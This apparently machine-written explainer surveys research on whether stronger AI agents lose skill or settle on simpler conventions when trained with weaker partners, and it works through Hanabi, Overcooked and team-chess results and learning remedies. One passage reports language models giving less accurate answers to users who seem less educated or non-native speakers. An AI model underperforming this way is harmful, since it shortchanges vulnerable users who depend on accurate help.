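# Do stronger agents play down to weaker partners they are trained with?

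## How agents are trained together and what makes one stronger

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and picks actions, such as one that plays a video game, controls a robot, or responds to another language model. What an agent learns depends on the other agents, because the actions that work best with a skilled partner may work poorly with a weak one. A strong agent that trains with a weak one may therefore change how it plays. The change may be useful, as when a good tennis player feeds easy balls to a beginner, or the agent may lose some of its skill.

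Much of the evidence comes from cooperative games, in which all players receive the same reward.

### Policies, rewards and conventions

A policy is an agent's rule for assigning a probability to each available action, based on what the agent has seen and done so far. The policy is usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers are called weights. A reward is a number that the environment returns after an action, such as 20 points for serving a dish. Training changes the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

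For two policies *a* and *b*, the expected joint return is the total reward that the pair collects in one episode, averaged over many episodes:

J(a, b) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r_T is the reward at the last, and E is the average over the randomness in the game and in both policies. J measures how well the pair does together, so it does not by itself show how much either partner contributed.

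The best response to *b* is the policy *a* that maximizes J(a, b). For an agent that will meet several partners, *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) defines the best response as the policy with the highest average J over the pool of partners. That policy may score lower with a particular partner than a specialist would, because it has to spend part of the episode working out which partner it is playing with.

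The best response often depends on a convention. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, and collide if they choose differently. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) presents the simplest form of this game, which the philosopher David Lewis used in 1969. Each player picks A or B, and both get 1 if the choices match and 0 if they do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises Lewis's account of a convention as an arbitrary and self-perpetuating solution to a recurring problem of this kind. It is arbitrary because another solution would have worked, and self-perpetuating because nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it. A driver who switches to the left while everyone else keeps right will crash.

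Sriraman and colleagues add that some conventions give much higher rewards than others, which Lewis's driving game does not show. A pair can follow a poor convention, and each partner will still do worse by abandoning it alone.

### Three test games

**Overcooked** is a simplified version of a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In the version that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it, and both receive 20 points. Each cook can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. One kitchen is so cramped that the cooks keep bumping into each other. In another, the equipment is placed so that neither cook can serve a dish without the other.

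**Hanabi** is a card game for two to five players who see everyone's cards except their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, set out the rules. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. On each turn a player does one of three things:

- give a hint, which costs one of eight shared tokens and points out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one rank;
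- discard a card, which recovers a token;
- play a card without seeing it, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card does not fit.

Each card on a stack scores a point, so 25 is the maximum, and a team that loses all three lives scores 0. Some researchers let such a team keep its points, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. The tokens run out long before the players can tell one another the colour and rank of every useful card, so good teams give their hints extra meaning. A player who hears that a single card is red may infer that it is playable, because a teammate would have had little reason to mention it otherwise. Such inferences are conventions, which work only if both players share them.

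**Team chess** has a strong and a weak player share one side. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) used two formats. In one, a coin toss before every move decides which teammate makes it, and the two may not consult. In the other, called hand and brain, the stronger player names a type of piece and the weaker one chooses the move.

### Whose weights change

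In *self-play* an agent trains with copies of itself. One set of weights controls both players, and training searches for the policy *a* that maximises J(a, a), so the agent never meets a partner weaker than its current self. This method produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, and Carroll and colleagues use a small example to explain why that success does not carry over to teamwork. In a competitive game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In a cooperative game, the agent plans for a perfect partner and aims for 8 points, having never learned to plan for a partner's mistakes. When the partner blunders, both get 1.

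An agent can instead train with a *frozen partner*, which cannot improve because only the learner's weights change. Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing Overcooked together and trained a network to predict each person's next action. They then trained a learner to play with this human model, which it could treat as part of its environment. The learner did best when it started in self-play and gradually switched to the human model, so it already had some skill when it met its less capable partner.

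An agent with frozen weights can still adapt to its partner during a game. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built Hanabi bots from more than 147,000 human games. The bots' weights stay fixed during testing, but their policies depend on the game's history, so an unexpected move by a partner changes how they play from then on.

With a *learning partner*, two separate agents update their weights at the same time, so each is adapting to a partner that keeps changing. A weak partner may catch up, which gives the strong agent less reason to simplify its play. The pair may also develop its own habits. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) warn in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* that agents trained together with few teammates can settle on conventions that work only within that group.

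*Population-based training* draws partners from a pool of different agents. In Carroll and colleagues' version, every agent in the pool learns. The algorithm pairs agents, trains them for a while, records their scores, and replaces the worst performers with slightly altered copies of the best. The pool can become less varied as a result. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that a shared reward pushes the agents in such a pool towards playing alike, so they end up not very different from self-play agents. A pool can also consist of frozen agents, whose weights no longer change, as in Fictitious Co-Play. Then only the new agent training with them learns.

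An agent can also be trained by revising its code, without changing any model weights. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models two hours to write a game-playing program, test it against itself and revise it.

### Cross-play

To find out whether agents share conventions, researchers pair agents that did not train together and compare their score with each agent's self-play score. For *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve Hanabi agents with the same self-play method but different random starting points and slightly different networks. The table below shows the averages they measured for two such agents, A and B.

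| | Partner: A | Partner: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **Agent B** | 2.52 | 23.97 |

Both agents are excellent players by the score on the diagonal, but they play very badly together. Hu and colleagues found, for example, that one agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card" while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". The two agents are equally skilled, and either meaning would work if both used it, but they follow different conventions.

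People also score poorly with such agents. Hu and colleagues asked twenty members of a board game club to play with a self-play bot that averaged 23.99 points when paired with a copy of itself. The human-bot teams averaged 9.15, even though the researchers let them keep their points after a third mistake.

The size of the drop depends on how much the new partner differs from the old one. Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, shuffles the card colours separately for each player during training so that the players cannot build private codes on particular colours. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player games, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with themselves, 17.36 with agents from other runs of the same method, and 12.18 in teams with bots that imitate people.

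Agents can train by self-play without developing private codes. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) trained agents by self-play on a written description of the game instead of the usual string of bits. Agents from separate runs scored about as well together as they did with copies of themselves. The researchers' explanation is that two situations that differ only in colour look almost the same in text, so an agent is less likely to treat them differently.

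The gap has also narrowed sharply in Overcooked V2, a harder successor to the original game. In one kitchen, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 172 with themselves and 36 with agents from other runs. Chirra and colleagues found that, in the same kitchen, programs written by the language model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 with themselves and 196 with programs from other runs.

### What "stronger" can mean

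Solo strength is how well an agent does the task alone, or in the ordinary game with no weaker teammate. It is easy to measure in chess, where two engines can play each other. Solo strength can also be mistaken for teamwork. Carroll and colleagues suspect that mixed teams of people and AI may have done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag because of the AI agents' individual ability. In other games the measure barely applies. Hanabi has no one-player form, and a lone cook can't serve any soup in the kitchen that requires two cooks.

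The self-play score, J(a, a), measures how well an agent does with a copy of itself. The average score across partners measures how well it does with unfamiliar agents. Rahman and colleagues weight each partner equally in this average and treat it as a measure of robustness.

These measures can put the same agents in different orders. The chess agents that Hamade and colleagues designed to suit a weak teammate beat the powerful engine Leela in team games, although they lose most ordinary games to it. In two-player Hanabi the order can reverse completely, as results from Chirra and colleagues show for three agents:

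| Agent | With itself | With other runs of the same method | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot | Average of the two bot scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 | 8.8 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 | 12.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 | 17.1 |

IPPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used here in self-play. Off-Belief Learning limits the hidden meanings agents can read into each other's past moves. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote its policy as code. The Will-Hanabi bot is a program from the game's online community that follows a published set of human conventions. IPPO has the highest self-play score and Claude Fable 5.1 the lowest, but their positions are reversed when ranked by average score over the two kinds of bot.

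That average covers very few partners, and without one of them, the Will-Hanabi bot, Off-Belief Learning and Claude Fable 5.1 are nearly equal. An agent's score with separately trained copies of itself is also a poor guide to how well it plays with other partners. A version of IPPO with more randomness in its training scored 24.43 when agents from separate runs were paired, almost the same as with itself, but only 11.64 with the bots trained on human games.

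A low joint score can also come mostly from unfamiliarity with a partner's conventions rather than from a lack of skill. When Chirra and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 a written description of the Will-Hanabi bot's conventions, its score with that bot rose from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. The same instructions slightly lowered its score with the bots trained on human games, from 19.34 to 18.17.

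## Four changes that can all look like playing down

A *downshift* is any move by a stronger agent towards simpler or lower-value behaviour because of a weaker partner. A downshift can be good or bad, and it may or may not last.

Suppose an expert Hanabi player spends a few months playing with a beginner. The beginner doesn't know that a hint about a single card means the card is playable, so the expert gives two hints, one for the colour and one for the rank. The pair makes fewer mistakes but runs out of hint tokens sooner than two experts would. Those months could affect the expert in four ways:

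- *Accommodation*: the expert meets an experienced player and goes straight back to single hints.
- *A lower-value convention*: the expert and the experienced player both give two hints, because each expects the other to need them. They could manage with one if they agreed to.
- *Capability regression*: the new teammate gives single hints and explains what they mean, but the expert can no longer work out which card to play.
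- *Norm regression*: the beginner used to groan when the expert reached for the wrong card, which the rules forbid. The expert now groans too, even among players who never do.

The table lists what must be true in each case. A test with a strong partner can take place while the agent is still working with the weak one. The last column covers the period after that work has ended and the agent has had a chance to readjust.

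| | With the weak partner | With a strong partner | After the weak partner has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | The pair does better than if the agent had played as usual | The agent plays at full strength | No trace remains |
| Lower-value convention | Both follow it, and neither gains by dropping it alone | The agent still follows it, although another convention would pay both more | It lasts until both partners switch, and the agent can switch |
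| Capability regression | The fall may or may not show | The agent does worse than it once did with equally good partners | The fall remains, even when the agent has every reason to do its best |
| Norm regression | The agent takes up the partner's worse conduct, and the score may even rise | The agent behaves worse than it once did, although this partner keeps to the better standard | The worse conduct remains |

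The expert can go back to single hints only with a partner who understands them, but could stop groaning without the partner's cooperation. Groaning helps the team win, so the score can't show that it is wrong. "Weaker" in this case refers to standards of conduct, so the partner whose norms spread may be a very good player.

One change can also lead to another. Giving two hints begins as accommodation and may become a convention. After years without practice, the expert may lose the skill of reading single hints.

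Some drops in performance fit none of the four changes. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that three language models answered less accurately when the user appeared to have little education or to be a non-native English speaker. This was not accommodation, because wrong answers don't help the user. It was also not a lasting loss of capability, because the models' weights stayed the same.

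### Why a low joint score proves none of them

Suppose a task has two steps, one for each partner, and both must succeed. An expert succeeds 95% of the time and a beginner 60%. Two experts complete the task about 90% of the time, while an expert and a beginner complete it 57% of the time, even though the expert plays the same way in both pairs. If the expert then makes the beginner's step easier but their own step harder, so that their success rates become 90% and 75%, the pair completes the task 67.5% of the time. That is still far below 90%, but the right comparison is with the 57% the same pair would have scored if the expert had played as usual.

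Real teams also lose points for reasons other than playing down. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026) built teams in which a weak language model assigned the work and submitted the answer, while a strong one searched the web. Before any training, such a team solved 48.3% of the questions, against 51.7% for the strong model alone. But 7.5% of the team's sessions ran out of time and scored zero, while none did when the strong model worked alone. The team solved about 52% of the questions in its remaining sessions. Timeouts could therefore explain the whole gap, without the strong model's searches getting any worse.

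A team can also do worse than its expert when the expert stands firm but is outvoted. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), Pappu, El and colleagues had four language models discuss a problem for four rounds and then take a majority vote. One task was to rank survival equipment after a crash on the moon, and one model received NASA's reasoning. Even when the others knew which model was the expert, the team's error was 82% higher than the expert's own. The gap tended to be larger when the other models proposed compromise rankings (a correlation of 0.55) and when the expert gave way to them (0.58). Only the expert's giving way lowers the stronger agent's own performance, and the team's score doesn't distinguish it from compromise by the others.

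Two identical agents can also get a low joint score. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave two agents half a maze map each and asked them to agree on a route. Nearly all of the 32 language models they tested did worse with an identical copy of themselves than alone with both halves. A weaker partner can also raise a score. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone got 55.5% right and a small language model got 39%, but working with the model raised people's scores by about 16 percentage points.

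### Three hard cases

A grandmaster who shares a side with a novice may pass over the move that would be best with a strong partner and choose one the novice can follow up, as Hikaru Nakamura has said he does. With the novice moving next, that choice may be the best response. Playing this way is accommodation if it helps the pair win more and the grandmaster plays normally in the next tournament.

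The expector, one of Hamade and colleagues' chess agents, meets the first condition. In the coin-toss format of team chess, its moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance each, compared with 1.16 for Leela on the opposing team. The expector's weak teammate lost 3.37 percentage points per move, while Leela's identical teammate lost 4.21. This gap arose partly because the expector also set traps for Leela's teammate. The expector's team won two-thirds of the game points.

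In ordinary chess against Leela, however, the expector took only 14% of the points, and another of their agents, the attuned agent, took 12.5%. These similar scores have different causes. The attuned agent is a copy of Leela that Hamade and colleagues retrained on team games, which changed its weights. The expector needed no training. It uses a strong engine to evaluate positions and picks its moves assuming that a weak player may soon take over. If that assumption were removed, the engine should still play at full strength.

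Language teachers come close to the second case, an expert who simplifies for years and can no longer do the hard version. Włosowicz (2017), in *English Language Attrition in Teachers*, gave an advanced English test to 39 Polish teachers who had finished their studies an average of ten years earlier. They generally agreed that they often had to simplify their English for pupils. They used articles correctly in 48% of the test sentences and gave wrong answers for 30% of the sentences in which they had to find and correct an error. This would be capability regression if they had once known the material, but nobody had tested them at graduation, and Włosowicz acknowledges that some may never have learned it.

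Wulyani, Elgort and Coxhead (2019), in *Exploring EFL teachers' English language proficiency*, tested 62 teachers and trainee teachers in Indonesia. Those with longer service had lower scores in academic vocabulary, reading and writing, with correlations between -0.30 and -0.37. Older teachers may have started from a lower level. Some also used little English even in class, so any decline could come from lack of practice rather than from simplifying their English for students. Asking the teachers would not have settled the matter, because 64% of those who answered a questionnaire believed that their English had improved since they qualified.

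Włosowicz also distinguishes losing a rule from losing quick access to it. This distinction is relevant to the third case, in which an agent keeps its skill but never uses it unless prompted. If a simple instruction restores the old play, the agent still has the capability and only its default has changed, but someone who doesn't know the instruction will still get the weaker play.

Further training can stop a language model from using knowledge it still has. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. Brief training on a few old examples can undo such a fall, which would be impossible if the model had lost the facts.

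Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, traced how hidden knowledge can later be lost. They taught a model two sets of facts about invented people and then trained it only on new facts. Recall of one old set collapsed, partly recovered although the model never saw those facts again, and then slowly declined. At first, the training shifted the model's internal representations of the old facts in the same direction, which hid the facts but left the differences between them intact. Later changes affected facts individually and gradually erased them. The experiment involved no partner and tested recall instead of play, but it gives a reason to test an unused skill more than once, because a skill that a prompt can recover today may be gone after more training.

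### Changes in conversation and changes in training

A language model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so a weak partner can influence it only through the text it has read. Davidson and colleagues paired OpenAI's o3 with the weaker gpt-4.1-mini on a maze task, where reaching the end scores 1. The pair scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. In one sample conversation that gpt-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied the weaker model's way of describing the maze and no longer tried to establish the whole map.

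The researchers also let two copies of a weak model begin and then replaced one with o3. The later o3 came in, the less it helped. This o3 had only the transcript to go on, so the transcript must have caused the effect. To show a downshift of this kind, a researcher needs to compare the model's behaviour in the conversation with its behaviour on the same task in a fresh one. Both conversations start from the same weights, so capability regression in the strict sense can't occur.

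Co-training updates an agent's weights on experience or feedback involving a partner, so it can cause a change that persists in a fresh conversation. Evidence of such a change has to include the agent's results before training and afterwards without the weak partner, along with an attempt to bring out hidden skill. It also helps to compare the agent with a second copy trained for just as long with a strong partner, since further training can disturb old skills whoever the partner is.

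Agents that keep notes fall between the two. Hwang and colleagues' agents wrote themselves instructions and memories that lasted from one task to the next, while their weights stayed the same. Deleting these notes would remove the change. Working with weaker teammates seems to have helped in this experiment. Under one set of rules, the strong web-searching model took over leadership of its team and soon did nearly all the work itself. It then solved 74.2% of the questions, compared with 49.2% for the same model after developing alone. The researchers ran the learning process only once under each set of rules, so a repeat might give a different gap.

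### Is a fall in solo strength a loss?

In the fourth hard case, an agent's solo strength falls while it becomes more useful to every partner it actually has. This counts as capability regression because the definition is based only on what the agent can do. If the agent will only ever work with weaker partners, it is debatable whether it has lost anything of value.

An agent's drop in strength is arguably no loss if the team doesn't need the missing strength. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, point out that the best-ranked tennis player isn't necessarily the best doubles partner. They simulated a person who accepts a program's confident recommendations and works out the doubtful cases alone, which takes effort. The program's accuracy on the doubtful cases doesn't help this person. The researchers retrained programs they had already trained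 for accuracy, this time to raise the team's payoff. On one artificial dataset, a program's accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.693, while the team's average payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. The simulated person was always right when working alone, so this partner wasn't weak, but consulting them took effort.

Riedl and Weidmann's results also support judging the two abilities separately. They estimated how well people solve problems alone and with AI, and found a correlation of 0.64 between the two in the group they could measure best. At least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI had no linear relation to their solo ability.

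But a correlation of 0.64 is substantial, and solo ability also contributed to how well people did with AI. Giving up solo ability may therefore hurt the team too. In nine of Bansal and colleagues' twelve main comparisons, the team's actual payoff fell after retraining. For predictions of deaths in hospital, it fell from 0.800 to 0.765. Retraining had raised the *expected* payoff, which depends on how confident the program is, without improving the decisions themselves.

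An agent's future partners are also hard to know. Hamade and colleagues trained agents to suit one weak chess engine. When partnered with another weak engine of similar strength but a different style, those agents lost to Leela's team. A partner may also improve, leave, or make a mistake that only a stronger player would notice.

Whether the drop in an agent's own skill matters depends on how much its partners gained. If they gained nothing, the drop is a loss even for an agent that never works alone. A large gain may justify it, and with software the harm can be small because the earlier version can be kept. A chess team can use the original Leela for ordinary games and the retrained copy beside a weak teammate. A teacher can't go back to an earlier copy, and neither can an agent that keeps learning on the job unless someone has saved its old weights.

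## Why reward can favour the simpler convention

A strong agent may keep playing simply even with strong partners, because that is what its training rewards. The argument for this has six premises:

1. Training moves the agent towards whatever earns the most, on average, with the partners it meets.
2. A hard convention pays well, but only if the partner can do its part. A simple one pays less but works with anyone.
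3. Many of the partners are weak.
4. The agent plays the same way with every partner.
5. A partner's skill does not depend on how the agent plays.
6. The agent cannot do better by leaving its partner out and doing the task alone.

If all six hold, the agent will settle on the simple convention even if it could play the hard one perfectly.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent chooses the convention and its partner tries to follow it. The hard convention earns a reward of 10 if the partner succeeds, which happens with probability *q*, and 0 otherwise. The simple convention always earns 6. The hard convention therefore earns 10*q* on average, and is better only if *q* exceeds 0.6.

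Now let a share *w* of the partners be weak, with *q* = 0.3, and let the rest be strong, with *q* = 0.95. A *compromise policy* behaves the same with every partner and is tuned to the average one. If it always uses the hard convention, it earns

10 × [0.3*w* + 0.95(1 − *w*)] = 9.5 − 6.5*w*

This falls below 6 once *w* exceeds 3.5/6.5, or about 0.54. A *conditional policy* works out what its partner can do and acts accordingly. The table compares the options when 60% of partners are weak.

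| Policy | With a weak partner | With a strong partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hard | 3 | 9.5 | 5.6 |
| Always simple | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Conditional | 6 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

The best compromise policy is to play simply. It beats the hard convention by only 0.4 points on average, and the agent scores 3.5 points less in every game with a strong partner. A small change in the mix of partners can also reverse the choice. If 50% of partners were weak, always playing hard would earn an average of 6.25 points, and the agent would keep the hard convention.

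### If the agent can tell its partners apart

The conditional policy earns the most, so reward favours it over either compromise whenever the agent can identify its partner. In the example, one game gives the agent enough information to choose a convention. Suppose it knows the numbers above and tries the hard convention once with a new partner. If the attempt fails, there is a 95% chance that the partner is weak, and the agent should switch to the simple convention. If it succeeds, that chance is 32%, and the agent should continue with the hard one. The trial lowers the average score in the first game by 0.4 points, but the information raises it in the next game by about 0.8 points, so the agent gains overall even if the two play together only twice.

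Testing a partner also loses little reward in practice. Sriraman and colleagues trained agents to test whether a partner could manage a better convention before settling on one. In a matching game of twenty rounds, their agents spent three to six rounds testing a partner who could not change, while most other agents adapted to that partner within three. Across their games, when some conventions earned more reward than others, testing reduced the reward by up to 5% with inflexible partners and increased it by 10–50% with adaptable ones.

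An agent that knows what its partner can do may still not know which convention the partner will follow. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), an agent playing Overcooked learned its partner's limits over repeated games. It then assigned the partner far fewer actions that the partner could not perform, but its plans still differed from the partner's because several plans earned about the same reward.

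The original argument is therefore strongest when the agent meets each partner only once and has no other sign of the partner's skill, or when the agent has no memory of earlier rounds.

### If the agent can do the task alone

Suppose the agent could earn 8 points by working alone. It would then never choose the simple convention, which pays 6. But a compromise policy would also give up the hard convention sooner, because working alone beats the hard convention's average of 9.5 − 6.5*w* once more than about 23% of partners are weak, compared with 54% for the simple convention. The agent would keep using its own skills, but would lose 1.5 points in every game with a strong partner and might forget how to cooperate.

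The option to play alone would make no difference if the agent could earn only 4 points that way, and some games, such as Hanabi, do not offer that option.

### If the partner can learn

A weak partner may improve with practice. Suppose 50 rounds of the hard convention raise a partner's *q* from 0.3 to 0.9, with all the improvement coming at the end. During those rounds the pair earns 3 points a round instead of 6 and falls 150 points behind. It then earns 9 a round, so it catches up after 50 more rounds and is ahead from then on. If *q* rises steadily instead, the pair never falls more than about 38 points behind and catches up by round 50.

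A short-sighted learner never starts, because the first rounds pay only half as much as the simple convention. Many reinforcement learning algorithms count a reward for less the later it comes, multiplying it by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. If the improvement comes all at once, teaching the partner is worthwhile only if

2γ⁵⁰ > 1

which requires γ to be above about 0.986. An agent with γ = 0.99 would teach its partner, while one with γ = 0.95 would not. If each round is a separate training episode, even a γ close to 1 does not help, because the agent is trying to maximise its reward within the current episode and the benefits of teaching come in later ones.

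The pair can then get stuck on the simple convention. Playing it gives the partner no practice at the hard one, so *q* stays at 0.3 and the simple convention remains the better choice. A researcher who measured the partner's skill would find that the agent was right to play simply, even though this is why the partner never improved.

In *ColorGrid* (2025), a follower had to work out which colour of block to collect from the behaviour of a leader whose weights were frozen, and it lost points for collecting the wrong colour. When picking up an unknown block lost points on average, the follower learned to avoid all blocks. It could learn the task when the researchers phased the penalty in gradually, so that early mistakes lost it fewer points. The experiment shows how early losses can stop an agent from learning something worthwhile, but it did not involve a weak agent holding back a strong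 one, because the leader was better informed than the follower.

Language models can get stuck in a similar way without any change to their weights. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models repeatedly negotiated how to divide resources. After overdrawing the shared supply, they repeated the division only 0.6% of the time. When a division stayed within the supply but was worse than it could have been, they repeated it 29.2% of the time, and 40.7% if the scenario stayed the same from round to round. The models had less reason to try something else when the outcome was acceptable, even if it wasn't the best.

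Teaching also requires the partner to succeed occasionally. *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Wiegand, 2003) gives the example of a chess grandmaster playing a small child, who learns from each game only that she lost. A partner with *q* = 0.3 succeeds about 15 times in 50 rounds and can learn from those successes. With *q* = 0.01, it would probably never succeed in those rounds and might learn nothing.

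### Relative overgeneralization

An agent can settle on a simple convention even when its partner can use the harder one. While both are learning, each tries many actions, so a capable partner can look unreliable. The agent then tends to prefer actions that do reasonably well whatever the partner does over actions that do best when the partner responds correctly, a tendency called *relative overgeneralization*.

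Wiegand found this in cooperative coevolution, a method that evolves a separate population of candidate actions for each team member. A candidate's score depends on the partners it meets from the other population. If the score is an average over all those partners, the winners tend to be what *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* calls "jacks-of-all-trades". Wiegand showed that this can happen even with infinitely large populations and no random error, so collecting more data would not necessarily help.

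The climbing game, a standard test since 1998 that *QSIM* (2026) still uses, shows how reward can favour the simpler convention. Two agents each choose *a*, *b* or *c* without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the same reward. The last column gives the first agent's average reward if its partner chooses at random.

| First agent's action | Partner plays *a* | Partner plays *b* | Partner plays *c* | Average |
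|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| *b* | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

The highest reward is 11, when both agents play *a*, but early in training *a* has the worst average reward and *c* the best. If both agents move to *c*, they get 5. The first agent can then raise this to 6 by switching to *b*, and its partner can raise it to 7 by doing the same. They then stay at 7, because an agent that switches to *a* alone lowers the reward to −30. If the partner sometimes plays *a* and otherwise plays *b*, *a* is the first agent's best choice only when the partner plays it more than 73% of the time.

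Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2007), in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, tested this with ordinary Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate *Q* of each action's value and updates it after every reward *r*:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α sets how far each reward moves the estimate. In 3,000 trials of 7,500 rounds each, the agents finished on the best pair of actions only 12.1% of the time.

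*Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) shows that the problem affects policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, as well as Q-learning. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues placed two agents in a small grid world and calculated the value of every action exactly. The ordinary learners still gathered at a safe position instead of the best position, where a partner's wrong step carried a 10-point penalty.

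In some cooperative tasks, one partner's mistake does much less harm. When Matignon and colleagues had two simulated robots keep a ball in the middle of a table, ordinary Q-learning did only slightly worse than a single program controlling both robots. Relative overgeneralization is a danger mainly when trying the best joint action brings a large penalty if one partner gets it wrong.

### Lenient and hysteretic learning

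The two classic remedies make an agent slower to reduce its estimate of an action's value after a bad result. With *lenient learning*, the agent ignores most low rewards at first and counts more of them as training goes on. Suppose the first agent in the climbing game tries each action five times with a random partner and counts only the best result. Its expected scores are 9.4 for *a*, 6.7 for *b* and 4.3 for *c*, which puts the actions in the right order.

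*Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013) describes a version that keeps a separate "temperature" for each action. A high temperature makes the agent likely to ignore a low reward, and the temperature falls a little each time the agent chooses that action. On average, 992 of every 1,000 runs of the climbing game ended with both agents playing *a*.

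The leniency has to fade because a high reward can be luck. In a harder version of the game, playing *b* together gave a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, while playing *a* together gave either 10 or 12. The agents at first valued *b* at about 14. As they began to count the zeros, their estimate fell towards the true average of 7 and they tried other actions. About 94% of runs ended with the agents playing *a*, against about 40% for an earlier method that favours actions according to the highest reward each has produced.

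*Hysteretic learning* uses two learning rates, a larger one, α, for good surprises and a smaller one, β, for bad ones:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q) if r ≥ Q

Q ← Q + β(r − Q) if r < Q

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, Matignon and colleagues' agents found the best pair of actions in 99.5% of trials. Suppose an expert values *a* at its full 11 points, then plays it with a beginner who plays *b*, and receives −30. Ordinary learning with α = 0.1 would lower the expert's estimate to 6.9, just below the 7 that *b* can earn, while hysteretic learning would lower it only to 10.6.

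β has to be above zero, because an agent that ignores bad results completely cannot notice that it and its partner have made incompatible choices. Matignon and colleagues showed this with a game that has two equally good solutions, both playing *a* or both playing *c*, and a penalty of 100 if one plays *a* and the other *c*. Agents that never lowered an estimate coordinated in only 50.6% of trials, about what they would get by picking between the two at random. Hysteretic agents managed 99.8%.

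The agents in these matrix games started with no skill and learned together, so the results show how two learners can reach a better convention. They don't show whether an already strong agent would keep such a convention when paired with a weak partner.

Both remedies can also be too patient with a partner who will never improve. In the earlier example, the hard convention is worth 3 points with a weak partner. With a frozen weak partner and the learning rates above, hysteretic learning would settle on an estimate of about

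10 × (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7) = 8.1

The agent would keep choosing the hard convention over the simple one and lose 3 points a round indefinitely. A lenient learner would eventually give up the hard convention, but with Panait and colleagues' settings, only after trying it roughly 1,300 times. That patience makes sense with a partner who needs 50 rounds to learn, but with one who can't learn at all, the learner just loses points.

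Recent work adapts the same idea to larger problems. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that ignores the training signal when an action turns out worse than expected. It beat strong alternatives on 13 of 19 tasks, including some in Overcooked, and matched them on the rest. In *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), each agent samples several possible next situations and learns from the most promising.

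Zhang and colleagues treat optimism as a preference for risk. In its simplest form, their agent replaces the average reward with

(1/β) ln E[exp(βr)]

where β now sets how much extra weight high rewards get. As β approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. With β = 0.3, the hard convention is worth 6.4 with a weak partner instead of 3, enough for the agent to prefer it to the simple one. In the grid world, this change moved the agents to the best position. On the ball-balancing task it mattered little, with average scores of 169.2 for the best optimistic version, 167.9 for hysteretic learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning. The differences were smaller than the variation between runs of ordinary Q-learning.

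*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) still lists hysteretic learning among the field's tools, but no method works in every setting. *CURO* (2022) reports that two later methods that had overcome relative overgeneralization in some tasks failed when it was severe. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2018) warns that fixing one learning problem often leaves a method vulnerable to others.

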